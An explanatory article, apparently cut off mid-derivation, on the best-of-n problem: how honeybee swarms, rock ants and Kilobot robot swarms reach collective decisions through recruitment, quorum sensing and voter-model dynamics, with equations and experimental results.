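# Best-of-n collective decisions: how groups without a leader find the best option, and when they fail

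## What is the best-of-n problem?

In the best-of-n problem, a group without a leader must agree on the best of several options. Honeybees and ants face it when they need a new home, and swarms of simple robots face it when they must settle on one path, building site or meeting place.

The bees are the clearest case. When a swarm has left its old hive, several hundred of its bees, called scouts, search the surroundings for cavities. They typically examine a dozen or more and judge each on at least six properties before the swarm moves, according to Seeley and Buhrman (2001). The large majority of scouts visit only one or two of the sites, according to *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2015), so perhaps hardly any have compared the best cavity with the runner-up, the comparison that matters most. The swarm still moves into a single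 cavity, usually a good one.

Seeley and Buhrman used the name "best-of-N" for the rule of sampling some number N of alternatives and then taking the best. They thought the rule suited a house-hunting swarm because the cavities stay available during the search and finding another takes little effort. Parker and Zhang (2009), in *Cooperative Decision-Making in Decentralized Multiple-Robot Systems*, brought the name into robotics, where it now refers to the problem of finding the best option, whatever rule the agents follow.

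### The definition

Later work on robot swarms mostly uses the definition from *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* (Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo, 2017). A swarm of N agents chooses among n options, and an agent's opinion is the option it currently supports. The swarm has made a collective decision once at least (1 − δ)N agents favour the same option, where δ is a tolerance set by the designer (0 ≤ δ ≪ 0.5). For example, with 100 agents and δ = 0.1, at least 90 must favour the same option. If δ = 0, all agents must agree, and the decision is a consensus.

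A swarm has to stay together, so δ must lie well below one half. Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole*, gives the example of a group about to emigrate, where members that favour another location may get lost once the majority sets off. A swarm that splits 55 to 45 has a majority but may lose nearly half its members.

Under this definition, even a swarm that agrees on the worst option has made a collective decision. *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2014) used an earlier, stricter definition, in which the problem is solved only if the swarm reaches consensus on the highest-quality option. The difference matters when comparing success rates across papers. If 95 out of 100 agents choose the best option, the swarm meets the first definition (for δ = 0.05) but not the second.

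The options must also be countable. A flock that settles on a common direction of flight chooses from a continuum, which is a different problem with its own literature. Division of labour is also a different problem, because the members of a colony should spread over several tasks instead of converging on one.

### Quality and cost

Each option has a quality ρ, scaled between 0 and 1, that combines the features agents look for and can measure. For bees, these include a cavity's volume, exposure and height above the ground. When there are two options, A is the better and B the worse. A higher quality ratio r = ρA/ρB makes them easier to tell apart, so a problem with r = 2 is easy and one with r = 1.05 is hard.

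The cost of an option is the average time an agent needs to take one sample of its quality. Agents do not measure cost and need not know it exists, but it still affects the decision because an agent that returns sooner can influence more of its peers. Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo illustrate this with ants that find the shorter of two paths. The ants complete the shorter path more often, so its pheromone trail grows faster, even though they do not measure path length or lay more pheromone per trip on the shorter path.

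Whether a physical feature counts as quality or cost therefore depends on the agents. Distance is a cost for robots that cannot measure it, but it is also a quality for robots that can measure it and are programmed to prefer nearby places. Energy use and danger count as quality unless they change how long it takes to sample an option. This distinction matters to engineers because a swarm can find the lowest-cost option without any sensor for cost, but its members must be able to sense quality to find the highest-quality option.

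The options can differ in quality, in cost, in both or in neither. When they differ in both, the better options can have either lower or higher costs. Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo use these distinctions to divide the problem into five variants, and their survey gives an example of each.

1. All options are equal in quality and cost. Garnier and colleagues (2007) had robots travel between a nest and a food site over two paths of the same length. Either path would do, and the swarm had only to settle on one of them. Chance fluctuations, which the robots' rules then amplify, decide which.
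2. Only the costs differ. In the experiment of Montes de Oca and colleagues (2011), teams of three robots carried heavy objects from a source to a destination by a long path or a short one. Both paths did the job, the robots measured neither, and the best option was the one of minimum cost.
3. Only the qualities differ. Parker and Zhang placed two sites of equal size symmetrically at the borders of an arena and lit one more brightly than the other. The robots carried light sensors and had to pick the brighter site.
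4. Both differ, and they agree. Garnier and colleagues (2009) asked robots to gather under the larger of two shelters. The larger shelter was the better one by the terms of the task, and wandering robots also stumbled on it more easily.
5. Both differ, and they conflict. Reina and colleagues (2015) put the richer of two food patches farther from the place where robots brought the food. Robots found the richer patch less often and took longer to reach it.

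In the fifth variant, no option is best in both quality and time, so someone must decide how much extra time a gain in quality is worth before any option can be called best. In an artificial swarm, the designer decides this. The survey found only two studies of this variant, and found that nearly all the research up to then had used two options.

In all five variants, qualities and costs may stay fixed or change while the swarm decides. Parker and Zhang studied a changing case in 2010, in which robots clearing debris from a site had to agree on whether the job was complete, so the right answer changed as they worked. A designer can aim for consensus when qualities are fixed, but consensus is risky when they change. If every agent supports one option, and agents sample only the option they support, none will notice that another has become better. Designers then prefer a large majority, with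 a few agents still exploring other options. The danger is lock-in, a stable agreement on a worse option that the group does not leave without help. In *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments*, Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues (2026) name lock-in as a key limitation of existing algorithms and say that most work still assumes an unchanging environment.

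The standard formulation also assumes that the agents already know that a decision is due and which options exist. In *The Neglected Pieces of Designing Collective Decision-Making Processes*, Khaluf, Simoens and Hamann (2019) object that real groups must first sense the need to decide and then discover the options, and that robotics researchers have worked mostly on the voting that comes afterwards. They also criticize most models for letting agents assess quality without error. The first objection applies to nearly everything in this field, and it limits how far laboratory results can be generalized. The criticism about error applies less to the robot experiments described next, at least the more recent ones.

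### Two standard tests and a small robot

Much of the evidence from robots comes from the Kilobot, a robot 3.3 cm across that costs about €110. Two vibrating motors move it on three stiff legs at a nominal 1 cm per second. It can sense the brightness of the surrounding light and exchange three-byte infrared messages with neighbours within 10 to 20 cm, but it cannot detect a wall. Researchers use it because of these limits, since a rule that works on a Kilobot requires very little of an agent.

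The first standard test is site selection, which copies the bees' situation. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo ran it in 2015 with 100 Kilobots in an arena of 100 by 190 cm. The nest was in the middle, with a site at each end, and a lamp at one end let the robots orient themselves. Five upside-down Kilobots under each border between nest and site simulated the site's quality by broadcasting its name and a number, 1 for site A and 0.5 for site B, so the quality ratio was 2.

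Each robot alternated between two phases. In the exploration phase it travelled to the site it currently supported, stayed there for a while, picked up the number and returned. In the dissemination phase it wandered about the nest and broadcast its opinion for a time proportional to the quality it had found. At the end of that phase it listened to its neighbours for three seconds, applied a decision rule that could change its opinion, and set out again. Over 90 minutes a robot made about seven such trips. No robot compared the two numbers, so site A could win only because its supporters advertised for longer and were therefore more likely to be heard. Most of the robot work uses this cycle, but the decision rule differs between studies.

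The swarm reached majorities above 95% for site A but never all 100 robots, because some lost their calibration, ran out of power, or short-circuited after collisions. This is a practical reason to set δ > 0. In a large group of physical machines, a few will always be out of action, so requiring consensus would make every run a failure. *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016) describes this experiment as the first in which a large robot swarm chose between options of different quality.

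The second standard test, collective perception, requires the robots to judge quality for themselves, without the help of beacons. They move over a floor of coloured tiles and must agree on which colour is more common. In the original 2016 version, which Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo describe in their survey, 20 e-pucks (small wheeled research robots) drove over a 2 by 2 m floor with black and white cells 10 cm wide. The quality of each option is the share of the floor that its colour covers. A robot takes the same time to read a black cell as a white one, so the options have equal costs and the test belongs to the third variant.

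A single robot's estimate can be very poor because the robot sees only the few tiles it crosses. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) used 50 Kilobots on red and blue tiles. They also collected 7,500 individual estimates from simulated robots, and these estimates scattered widely around the true proportion. A swarm can cope with that if the errors of many robots, over many trips, roughly cancel. The difficulty of a two-colour test depends partly on the quality ratio, which is about 1.22 when the floor is 55% red and 45% blue. Siemensma and colleagues stress that large or clustered tiles also make the task harder, even when the proportions stay the same, because a robot's successive samples then tend to repeat one another.

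Both tests normally offer two options. *Collective Ranking of Environmental Signals through Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2026) argues that this makes the black-and-white floor a poor guide to real tasks in which robots must rank many options. In its own task, eight agents rank 40 places.

### How to measure success

Researchers judge a decision by several measures, and the choice between them can change which rule looks best.

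Accuracy is the share of runs in which the group decides for the best option. Measuring it requires a threshold and a deadline. Zakir and colleagues, for instance, count a run as accurate if at least 75% of the swarm supports the best option within 200,000 time steps. Exit probability is a similar measure with no deadline. It is the chance that a finite population ends in consensus on the best option. The term comes from physicists' models of voters. Redner (2018) explains in *Reality Inspired Voter Models* that exit probability in these models depends on how many voters start on each side. Consensus time, the average time until everyone agrees, comes from the same models. Cohesion is the share of agents that hold the majority opinion, whichever option that is. Value is the reward the group gets from the option it chooses.

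The best-known conflict is between speed and accuracy. A group that settles quickly takes few samples and has less time to correct an early lead that B gained by chance.

High cohesion and high accuracy do not always go together. Zakir and colleagues compared two decision rules in swarms where robots sometimes changed opinion regardless of what the others thought. Under cross-inhibition, a rule that makes an agent uncommitted when it hears a conflicting opinion, the swarm almost always formed a large majority, but occasionally for the worse option. When robots instead copied a random neighbour, the swarm often stayed near an even split, slightly in favour of the better option, A. Random fluctuations sometimes carried it past the 75% threshold, more often for A than for B. Each crossing for A counted as an accurate decision, although the majority soon dissolved. Accuracy reported without cohesion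 can therefore make a group look successful when it has not reached a decision.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If ρA = 1, a group that picks B gives up one hundredth of the available quality when ρB = 0.99 and half of it when ρB = 0.5, but each choice counts as one error. A group that spends hours separating two nearly equal sites may score well on accuracy and still do worse, once the lost time is counted, than a group that takes either one immediately. Lost time matters to bees because they hang from a branch in the open while they decide.

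### Mean-field models, equilibria and chance

Experiments with a hundred robots are slow, so most of what is known about decision rules comes from mathematics and simulation. The basic tool is the mean-field model, which tracks the share of the population in each state instead of individual agents. It assumes that the population is very large, so that random fluctuations average out, and well-mixed, so that every agent is equally likely to meet every other.

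One equation from the model that Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo built for their 100 Kilobots shows the idea. Let D be the share of the swarm that is advertising A at a given moment and E the share that is away exploring A. Let T be the average length of an exploration phase and g the average time for which a robot would advertise an option of quality 1. Then

dD/dt = E/T − D/(ρA g)

The first term is the rate at which robots return from site A and start to advertise it, and the second is the rate at which robots stop advertising it. In the experiment, T was about 6 minutes and g was 8.4 minutes, so a supporter of A advertised for 8.4 minutes on average and a supporter of B, with ρB = 0.5, for 4.2 minutes. A matching equation describes the robots that advertise B, and two more describe the exploring robots. Those two include the decision rule, which determines the site a robot visits next. Site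 A's only advantage in the model is that its supporters advertise for longer.

An equilibrium is a state in which all these flows balance, so the shares stop changing even though the agents keep switching between activities. When every robot in this model supports A, for example, about 58% are advertising it at any moment and 42% are out visiting it. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

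Points on a line can represent the swarm's possible outcomes. The left end represents unanimous support for B, the right end represents unanimous support for A, and the points in between represent splits. Three patterns matter for what follows.

- The right end is stable, the left end is unstable, and every point between them drifts to the right. The swarm ends on A unless it started with no supporter of A at all. In the 2014 model of Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, the weighted voter model, agents copy a random neighbour and advertise in proportion to quality, and it behaves in this way.
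- Both ends are stable, and an unstable point lies somewhere between them. To the left of that point the swarm drifts to B, to the right of it to A. If agents follow the majority of a small group instead of one neighbour, the 2015 model gives this pattern.
- A single stable point lies in the interior of the line. The swarm settles into a lasting split, and if neither side has a large majority there, it is in deadlock. Zakir and colleagues found this pattern for swarms that copy neighbours but also receive some misleading information.

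A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population ends in that state. In the first pattern, the basin of A is the whole line except its left end. In the second, the unstable point separates two basins, and its position determines how much support A can lose before the swarm moves into the other basin. If the unstable point is at 30% support for A, a swarm that starts evenly split can lose some support for A by chance and still settle on A. If it is at 48%, even a small loss can put the swarm in the other basin.

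Chance affects the outcome in real groups because they are finite. In a mean-field model, a population that starts on A's side of the watershed always ends on A, but a few chance encounters in a row can carry a group of 50 across. Researchers study this with simulations that draw one random event at a time, usually with the Gillespie algorithm, and count how many runs end on each option. When Zakir and colleagues simulated cross-inhibition with a quality ratio of 1.22 and an even start, swarms of 50 ended on the worse option more often than swarms of 200. Chance can also be useful when two options are equal. The watershed is then exactly in the middle, so a mean-field population that starts evenly split would stay split forever, while any real group soon tips one way or the other.

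Such models predict where a swarm ends up better than how long it takes to get there. The mean-field model correctly predicted the final outcome for the 100 Kilobots, but the robots took about three times as long as the equations implied. Robots get in each other's way, and they do not mix perfectly. If supporters of A gather near site A and supporters of B near site B, each robot mostly receives the opinion it already holds. Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues warn that in extreme cases this alone can deadlock the swarm, and they gave their robots special routines for moving around the nest to prevent it. Zakir and colleagues got closer agreement on the final split by including their robots' exploration and dissemination phases in the equations, and 24 runs with 50 physical robots followed the predicted trends.

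## How do honeybees and ants choose a nest, and how do they know they have chosen?

Scout bees visit and advertise sites in much the same cycle as the Kilobots in the site-selection test. The Kilobots continued until the experimenters ended the run, but a swarm of bees has to leave its branch all at once, so some of the bees must recognize that the swarm has chosen and rouse the rest. Ants moving to a new nest have the same problem. Both bees and ants treat the decision as made once a site has a certain number of supporters, called a quorum.

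### How a swarm decides

A honeybee colony divides in late spring or early summer. The old queen leaves with at least half of the workers, up to about 10,000 bees, and they settle in a cluster on a nearby branch. While scouts search for a nest site, the other bees keep still, probably to save energy. In the 1950s the zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed that some bees dancing on such a cluster carried no nectar or pollen, and worked out that they were reporting nest sites. At first they danced for many sites. Over hours or days the number of sites fell, usually to one, and the swarm flew there. In a 2006 article in American Scientist, Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe how the bees narrow the choice.

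A scout advertises her site with the waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen from side to side, circles back to where she began and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run indicates the site's direction, and the duration of the run indicates its distance. She performs more circuits for a better site. After her first visit, she may perform 100 or more for an excellent site but only about a dozen for a mediocre one.

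Seeley and Buhrman measured this by filming two swarms whose scouts were dancing for a 40-litre nest box and a 15-litre one at the same time. Dances for the larger box contained about 36 waggle runs on average, against 14 for the smaller, because the scouts danced for about twice as long and circled back faster between runs. Individual dances varied so much, however, that a bee following only one could have learned little about the box's quality. The difference was clearer across the whole swarm, since the larger box also had more dancers and received six to nine times as many waggle runs in total.

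A scout revisits her site several times and dances after each visit, but each dance is about 15 circuits shorter than the one before. Seeley, Visscher and Passino give the example of two scouts whose first dances have 90 and 30 circuits. The first scout performs a total of 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits, and the second performs 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total number of circuits.

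Bees that follow a dance fly to the site, inspect it themselves, and dance for it only if they approve. They seem to choose at random which dance to follow, so a site attracts visitors roughly in proportion to its share of the dancing.

Scouts eventually stop dancing even for excellent sites, and about 80% of those that abandon a site do not dance again. Every site therefore keeps losing supporters, and their replacements must come from a limited pool of uncommitted scouts. Once the best site attracts most of that pool, the others lose supporters faster than they gain them. Given time, nearly all the dancing is for the best site the scouts have found. Scouts can also interrupt rival dancers with a stop signal, but in a mathematical model by Mary Myerscough, recruitment and abandonment were enough to produce this result.

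### The five-box experiment

Seeley and Buhrman tested how well swarms choose on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which is nearly treeless and so has few natural cavities. They used five swarms of about 7,500 bees each and offered every swarm five nest boxes 250 m away. One box held 40 litres and the other four held 15 litres, and all had the same small entrance. In earlier trials, swarms had preferred 40 litres but accepted 15 litres once the researchers spoiled the larger box by widening its entrance, so all five boxes were acceptable homes. The large box stood in a different place in each trial, and the people counting scouts did not know which one it was.

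Four of the five swarms chose the large box. In the first trial, scouts found a small box at 8:43 and the large one only at 12:26. Until then, scouts danced so little for the small boxes that hardly any bees gathered there. Interest in the large box then grew quickly, and the swarm took off towards it at 16:50. In the third trial, the swarm chose the large box although scouts had found a small one about four hours before it. Weak dancing for a mediocre site thus keeps it available as a fallback and gives the swarm time to find something better.

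In the fourth trial, the swarm chose a small box. Scouts had found that box first, but this does not seem to explain the choice, since another small box had more visitors at the end of the first day. On the second day, scouts from the other boxes hardly danced, including those that had visited the large box, which was the best option. Seeley and Buhrman could not explain why.

Five swarms are a very small sample. If the swarms had chosen at random, the probability of exactly four correct choices would have been 0.0064, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the result is compatible with a true success rate between about 28% and 99% (an exact 95% confidence interval). It is also weak evidence about close contests, because one box was clearly better than four equal ones. "Better" here means preferred by bees, since Seeley and Buhrman had not yet measured whether colonies do better in larger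 boxes.

### Copying and private assessment

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem partly explains why a process with so much copying is reliable. If the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right more often than not, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. But scouts are only partly independent, because dances steer them towards sites that others already support.

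To find out how much independence the bees need, List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, simulated 200 scouts and five sites. They gave the sites qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10, so the quality ratio of the best two was only 1.11. In each time step, a scout that is not dancing takes up site j with probability

p = (1 − λ)π + λf

Here π is the chance of finding site j unaided (5% for every site), f is the share of scouts now dancing for site j, and the weight λ measures interdependence. At λ = 0 scouts ignore each other's dances, and at λ = 1 they find sites only through dances.

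The scout then dances for a time equal to the site's quality multiplied by a random error. When errors are small, a scout typically rates a site of quality 10 at between 8.2 and 12.2. When they are large, the range is 3.7 to 27.2. With probability μ, a scout skips this assessment and dances for a time unrelated to quality. The table shows how often the best site won when every scout made her own assessment (μ = 0), in 250 runs per setting. A clear win required more than twice as many dancers as the runner-up and more than 20% of all scouts dancing. A simple lead required only that the site have more dancers than any other.

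| Interdependence | Clear win, small errors | Clear win, large errors | Simple lead, small errors | Simple lead, large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8 | 98% | 80% | 100% | 95% |
| λ = 0.5 | 42% | 38% | 90% | 88% |
| λ = 0.2 | 4% | 3% | 70% | 76% |

When scouts copied each other less, the most common failure was indecision. At λ = 0.2, the best site still led in most runs, but few runs produced a clear winner. Large errors by individual scouts did little harm because they mostly cancelled out across all 200.

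When List and colleagues then removed copying (λ = 0), no clear winner emerged. When they instead removed private assessment (μ = 1, with λ = 0.8), the scouts agreed quickly, but on whichever site happened to gain early support. In the run shown in the paper, that was the second-worst of the five. List and colleagues compare this to people choosing the busiest restaurant. If everyone does so, they may all end up in the worst one on the street. Scouts do well when they let others influence which site they visit but judge its quality themselves. Some independent search is also necessary, because at λ = 1 no scout can discover a site that nobody is advertising.

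The physicist Tobias Galla later simplified the model by giving dancers a constant chance of stopping in each time step, which made mean-field equations possible. March-Pons, Ferrero and Miguel (2024), in *Consensus formation and relative stimulus perception in quality-sensitive, interdependent agent systems*, used these equations to study choices between two sites. Let a be the share of scouts dancing for A, u the share that are uncommitted, and q the quality of A on the same scale as before. Then

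da/dt = u[(1 − λ)π + λa] − a/q

The first term is the rate at which uncommitted scouts commit to A, and the second is the rate at which A's dancers stop. A matching equation describes B.

Suppose A has quality 10, B has quality 7, and both are equally easy to find (π = 0.1). Without copying, the equations settle at 37% of scouts for A, 26% for B and 37% uncommitted, so the ratio of support matches the ratio of quality, about 1.4. With copying at λ = 0.6, they settle at 73% for A, 12% for B and 15% uncommitted, which raises the ratio of support to about 6.

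March-Pons and colleagues found that more copying among scouts produced larger majorities but slowed the decision, especially between sites of similar quality. When scouts could find sites more easily on their own, they decided faster but with a smaller majority, because their discoveries kept adding support to both sites. The smallest difference in quality the swarm could detect grew in proportion to the average quality of the sites, a pattern psychologists call Weber's law. Such a swarm can tell qualities of 2 and 3 apart more easily than 9 and 10.

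Copying can also maintain support for a site that is hard to find. In one case that March-Pons and colleagues analysed, scouts could easily find site B (quality 7) but could learn of site A (quality 10) only from scouts already dancing for it. A kept its supporters only if λ was above about 0.43. All these results assume a well-mixed swarm. Earlier experiments with small robots came close to these results only when the communication network connected a large part of the group.

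### How scouts sense a quorum

The model of List and colleagues checks which site is ahead after 300 time steps, but real scouts need a cue that a site has been chosen. Many researchers had assumed that scouts wait until all the dancers agree, although 2 of the 19 swarms Lindauer watched had taken off while their dancers were still divided. *Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) compared this idea, called consensus sensing, with quorum sensing, in which scouts respond to the number of bees at a site.

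Seeley and Visscher placed microphones inside four swarms, filmed the dances, and counted the scouts in and around two nest boxes every five minutes. They could tell when the scouts considered the decision made, because scouts then start a signal called piping. A piping scout presses her body against another bee and vibrates her wing muscles. This prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to about 35°C, which usually takes an hour or more.

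The results ruled out consensus sensing. In one swarm, piping started twice while the dances were split almost evenly between the two boxes. In another, nearly all the dances were for one box from the start, but piping started only when about 20 bees had gathered there. Piping stopped when their number fell to about 10 and started again when it recovered. Whenever piping began, at least 10 to 15 bees were at one of the boxes. Scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, so 15 bees at a box means about 150 are visiting it overall.

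These counts showed only a correlation, so the researchers next manipulated the number of bees at a box, in the experiment reported in American Scientist. They put five identical, desirable boxes close together at one spot. Scouts spread out over the five boxes, so a quorum took longer to form at any one of them. In a control trial, each swarm found a single box at a different spot. The swarms took 442 minutes on average to take off with five boxes and 196 minutes with one. Only four swarms took part, but all four showed a marked delay. The extra boxes should have made little difference if scouts were waiting for the dancers to agree on a location. How a scout senses the number of others is unclear. She may see them, smell them or notice how often she bumps into them.

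A swarm can split even after its scouts reach a quorum. In one of Seeley and Visscher's swarms, both nest boxes had a quorum of scouts, and the dancers were still divided at take-off. The swarm split in the air, the larger part travelled about 40 m, and the bees then settled again. The swarm took off successfully about an hour later. One of Lindauer's swarms lost its queen in such a split. Splits are uncommon because dancers usually reach agreement while the swarm is warming up.

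Waiting for full agreement would avoid this danger, but scouts would have to keep track of all the dances, and a single bee that persisted in dancing for a poor site could delay the swarm. Meanwhile, the bees would be using up their food reserves and might be caught in the rain. A quorum lets them start as soon as enough scouts have approved a site, and it still protects them from one scout's mistake. If she overrates a poor site, the bees she recruits will probably rate it lower and dance less, so the quorum will not form.

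In a simulation by Seeley, Visscher and Passino, a low quorum led to fast but often wrong decisions, and raising it made decisions slower and more accurate. They judged 15 to 20 bees to be a good compromise, close to the 10 to 20 they had observed at real sites, and infer that natural selection has tuned the number. The match is consistent with that view, but what counts as a good compromise depends on how much an hour's delay harms a swarm. When the simulated scouts' dancing declined more slowly than that of real scouts, several sites often reached a quorum at once. When it declined faster, the swarm struggled to reach a quorum at any site.

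### House-hunting ants

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* also uses a quorum, but its scouts recruit nestmates one at a time, rather than laying scent trails as foraging ants of other species do. When something damages the nest, a minority of the colony go out to search for a new one. An ant that finds a possible home waits before she recruits, and the better the site, the shorter the wait. She then leads a nestmate there in a tandem run. The follower learns the route and can assess the site herself. Good sites therefore fill up faster, without any ant needing to compare two of them.

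Once an ant meets enough nestmates at the new site, she stops leading tandem runs and starts carrying the colony's passive members there one by one, which is about three times as fast. Seeley and Visscher describe an experiment in which Pratt and colleagues (2002) offered ants a single site and varied the number of nestmates inside it. Ants switched to carrying when they found roughly 9 to 17 others.

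Ants that are carried to a nest don't choose it, so carrying spreads a decision without any new assessment. The simulated swarm with μ = 1 was unreliable for the same reason. The quorum makes carrying safer by delaying it until several ants have inspected the site and recruited to it. Rock ants lower the quorum when conditions are harsh and they need shelter quickly. The colony then moves sooner, but it relies on fewer assessments and more often ends up in the worse nest.

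### The same sequence in robots

Parker and Zhang's 2009 algorithm copies the insects' sequence of search, deliberation and commitment. Parker's doctoral thesis, *Collective Decision-Making in Decentralized Multiple-Robot Systems* (2009), describes trials in which 11 real robots had to choose the brighter of two lamp-lit sites in a dark arena. The robots' light sensors were too noisy for a single robot to compare the sites reliably.

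In the search phase, either four robots or all 11 looked for the lamps. In the deliberation phase, a robot that had found a site recruited teammates to it, up to once a minute if the robot rated the site highly and as rarely as once every ten minutes if it rated the site poorly. Recruits visited the site and took their own reading before recruiting others.

Supporters of a site also tested for a quorum. Each robot asked teammates whether they supported its site and kept the latest 15 answers, whereas the insects gauge how many others are at the site. The robot committed once the share of "yes" answers reached a threshold of 33%, 53% or 80% (about 5, 8 or 12 of the 15). In the commitment phase, it told its teammates to commit to the same site. They did so without checking the site and passed the instruction on.

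Every trial ended in a unanimous decision. The robots chose correctly in at least 60% of trials with the 33% threshold and in about 80% or more with the higher thresholds. Parker counted a decision as correct if the group chose the site that had received the highest rating from any robot. Because the sensors were noisy, that might not be the brighter site. Each setting had only 20 to 26 trials, so small differences between settings mean little.

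In simulations, Parker also tested whether robots would do better if they compared sites directly and refused to switch to one they rated lower. This did not help, even with perfect sensors. Differences in how often the robots recruited were enough to give the better site the most support.

If the threshold is too low, the robots can commit before recruitment has had time to favour the better site. When all 11 robots search and each finds one of the two lamps, at least six must support the same one. Each of those six then has at least five supporters among its ten teammates, or 50%, which is above a threshold of 33%. In this setting, 8 of 20 decisions were wrong, and in three of those eight no robot had recruited any other. Parker also tried a threshold of 20% based on only five answers, so a single "yes" was enough. In 8 of 20 trials, the robots split their commitments between the two sites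 and had to win each other over before the group could agree.

A threshold that is too high delays a decision and can prevent it. Raising the threshold from 53% to 80% made the robots deliberate longer without a clear gain in accuracy. In the simulations, robots tested for a quorum as insects do, by counting the others at their site. With 12 robots and a quorum of 75%, a robot had to see nine others there at once. This happened so rarely that some groups never decided, even when enough robots supported the same site. Parker recommends a threshold of about 50% when there are several options and a higher one when there are only two, because one of two options can get half of the support by chance.

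## How can copying a random neighbour lead a group to the best option?

Parker and Zhang's robots searched for sites, recruited teammates and tested for a quorum. Valentini and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that, without the initial search and the quorum test, the robots' algorithm is close to the weighted voter model, in which agents copy a random neighbour and advertise their option in proportion to its quality. A large group that follows this rule settles on the better option almost every time.

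### Copying when the options are equal

The weighted voter model extends the classic voter model, which mathematicians introduced in the 1970s. In the classic model, each agent holds one of two opinions, A or B, and neither is better. At each step, a random agent adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. A finite group always ends up agreeing, because copying can change any state except unanimity.

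Suppose a share x of a well-mixed group supports A. A gains a supporter when the updating agent supports B and copies a neighbour that supports A, which has probability x(1 − x). A loses a supporter when the updating agent supports A and copies a neighbour that supports B, which has the same probability. Since gains and losses are equally likely, A's share goes up and down within a run, but its average over many runs stays at the initial value. Every run ends with a share of 1 or 0, so that average is also the fraction of runs that A wins. The exit probability for A therefore equals its initial share. If 30 of 100 agents start with A, A wins 30% of the time, and the same is true if 300 of 1,000 do.

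Larger groups also take longer. If each agent updates once per unit of time on average, the mean time to consensus is

−N[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

as *Reality Inspired Voter Models* derives. From an even split this is about 0.69N, so 100 agents need about 69 updates each and 1,000 agents need about 693. Plain copying can break a tie, but it cannot find the better of two options, and adding agents only slows it down.

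### Advertising in proportion to quality

In 2014, Valentini and colleagues kept the rule of copying a random neighbour and added the cycle of exploration and advertising that the 100 Kilobots later used. Each agent is in one of four states: advertising A, exploring A, advertising B or exploring B. A supporter of A advertises for a random time that averages ρA g, where ρA is the quality of A and g is the average time for an option of quality 1. It then picks a random advertiser within its range, adopts that agent's opinion and explores that agent's option for an average time T, whatever the option's quality.

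A site's quality plays no part in the switch itself. An agent that supports an excellent site will switch to a poor one if the neighbour it picks advertises the poor one. Valentini warns that outdated opinions can affect the decision, so the agent should poll neighbours just before it leaves. To keep the mathematics simple, advertising and exploration times both follow an exponential distribution, so an agent's chance of stopping in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already been advertising or exploring.

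Let DA and DB be the shares of the group that are advertising A and B, and EA and EB the shares that are exploring them. The chance that a randomly picked advertiser supports A is s = DA/(DA + DB). If travel takes no time, the mean-field equations are

dDA/dt = EA/T − DA/(ρA g)

dDB/dt = EB/T − DB/(ρB g)

dEA/dt = s[DA/(ρA g) + DB/(ρB g)] − EA/T

dEB/dt = (1 − s)[DA/(ρA g) + DB/(ρB g)] − EB/T

As in the Kilobot model, the first two equations balance returning explorers against agents that stop advertising. The last two describe the sites. The square bracket is the total flow of agents that have just stopped advertising either option. A fraction s of them leave for A and the rest for B. The final term in each equation is the flow of explorers returning to the nest.

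Adding the first and third equations gives the growth of A's total support, x = DA + EA. The returning explorers cancel out, and what remains simplifies to

dx/dt = [DA DB/(DA + DB)] × (1/ρB − 1/ρA)/g

The square bracket is positive as long as both options have advertisers, and the other factor is positive as long as A is better. So A's support grows until nobody supports B.

The equation is simplest when exploration takes a negligible part of the cycle. Then everyone is advertising, so DA = x and DB = 1 − x, and

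dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1/ρB − 1/ρA)/g

x rises whenever it is between 0 and 1, and stays constant at either end. Consensus on A is therefore the only stable state, and an infinite population reaches it from any nonzero initial support for A. The odds x/(1 − x) grow exponentially. If ρA = 1 and ρB = 0.5, they multiply by e (about 2.7) in every period of length g, so a group that starts with 1% support for A reaches 99% after about 9.2 periods.

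Advertising for longer helps A in two ways, and T determines which matters more. If exploration takes no time, supporters of both options advertise constantly, so neighbours hear a supporter of A as often as a supporter of B. A gains because its supporters reconsider less often, half as often in the example above. If exploration takes much longer than advertising, supporters of both options reconsider about equally often, roughly once per trip. A then gains because its supporters spend more of each cycle in the nest, where others can copy them.

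### How large must the group be?

A real group can lose the better option by chance. Suppose that a agents are advertising A and b agents are advertising B. Switches from B to A occur at rate

[ab/(a + b)] × 1/(ρB g)

because each of the b supporters of B stops at rate 1/(ρB g) and then picks a supporter of A with probability a/(a + b). Switches from A to B occur at the same rate with ρA in place of ρB. Dividing one by the other gives ρA/ρB, the quality ratio r. The next switch therefore goes towards A with probability r/(1 + r), however many supporters each side has. If r = 2, this is two chances in three.

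So the number of A's supporters follows a biased random walk that ends at 0 or N. The ratio doesn't depend on a, b or T, so the result also holds when exploration takes time.

The walk is the same as the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until either the gambler or the opponent has them all. Let P(k) be the chance that A wins when it has k supporters. After the next switch it has either k + 1 or k − 1, so

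P(k) = [r P(k + 1) + P(k − 1)]/(1 + r)

Rearranged, this means that each extra supporter raises A's chance by 1/r times as much as the previous one did. Adding up these shrinking steps, with P(0) = 0 and P(N) = 1, gives

P(k) = (1 − r^(−k))/(1 − r^(−N))

For an even split, k = N/2, and the formula reduces to

P(N/2) = 1/(1 + r^(−N/2))

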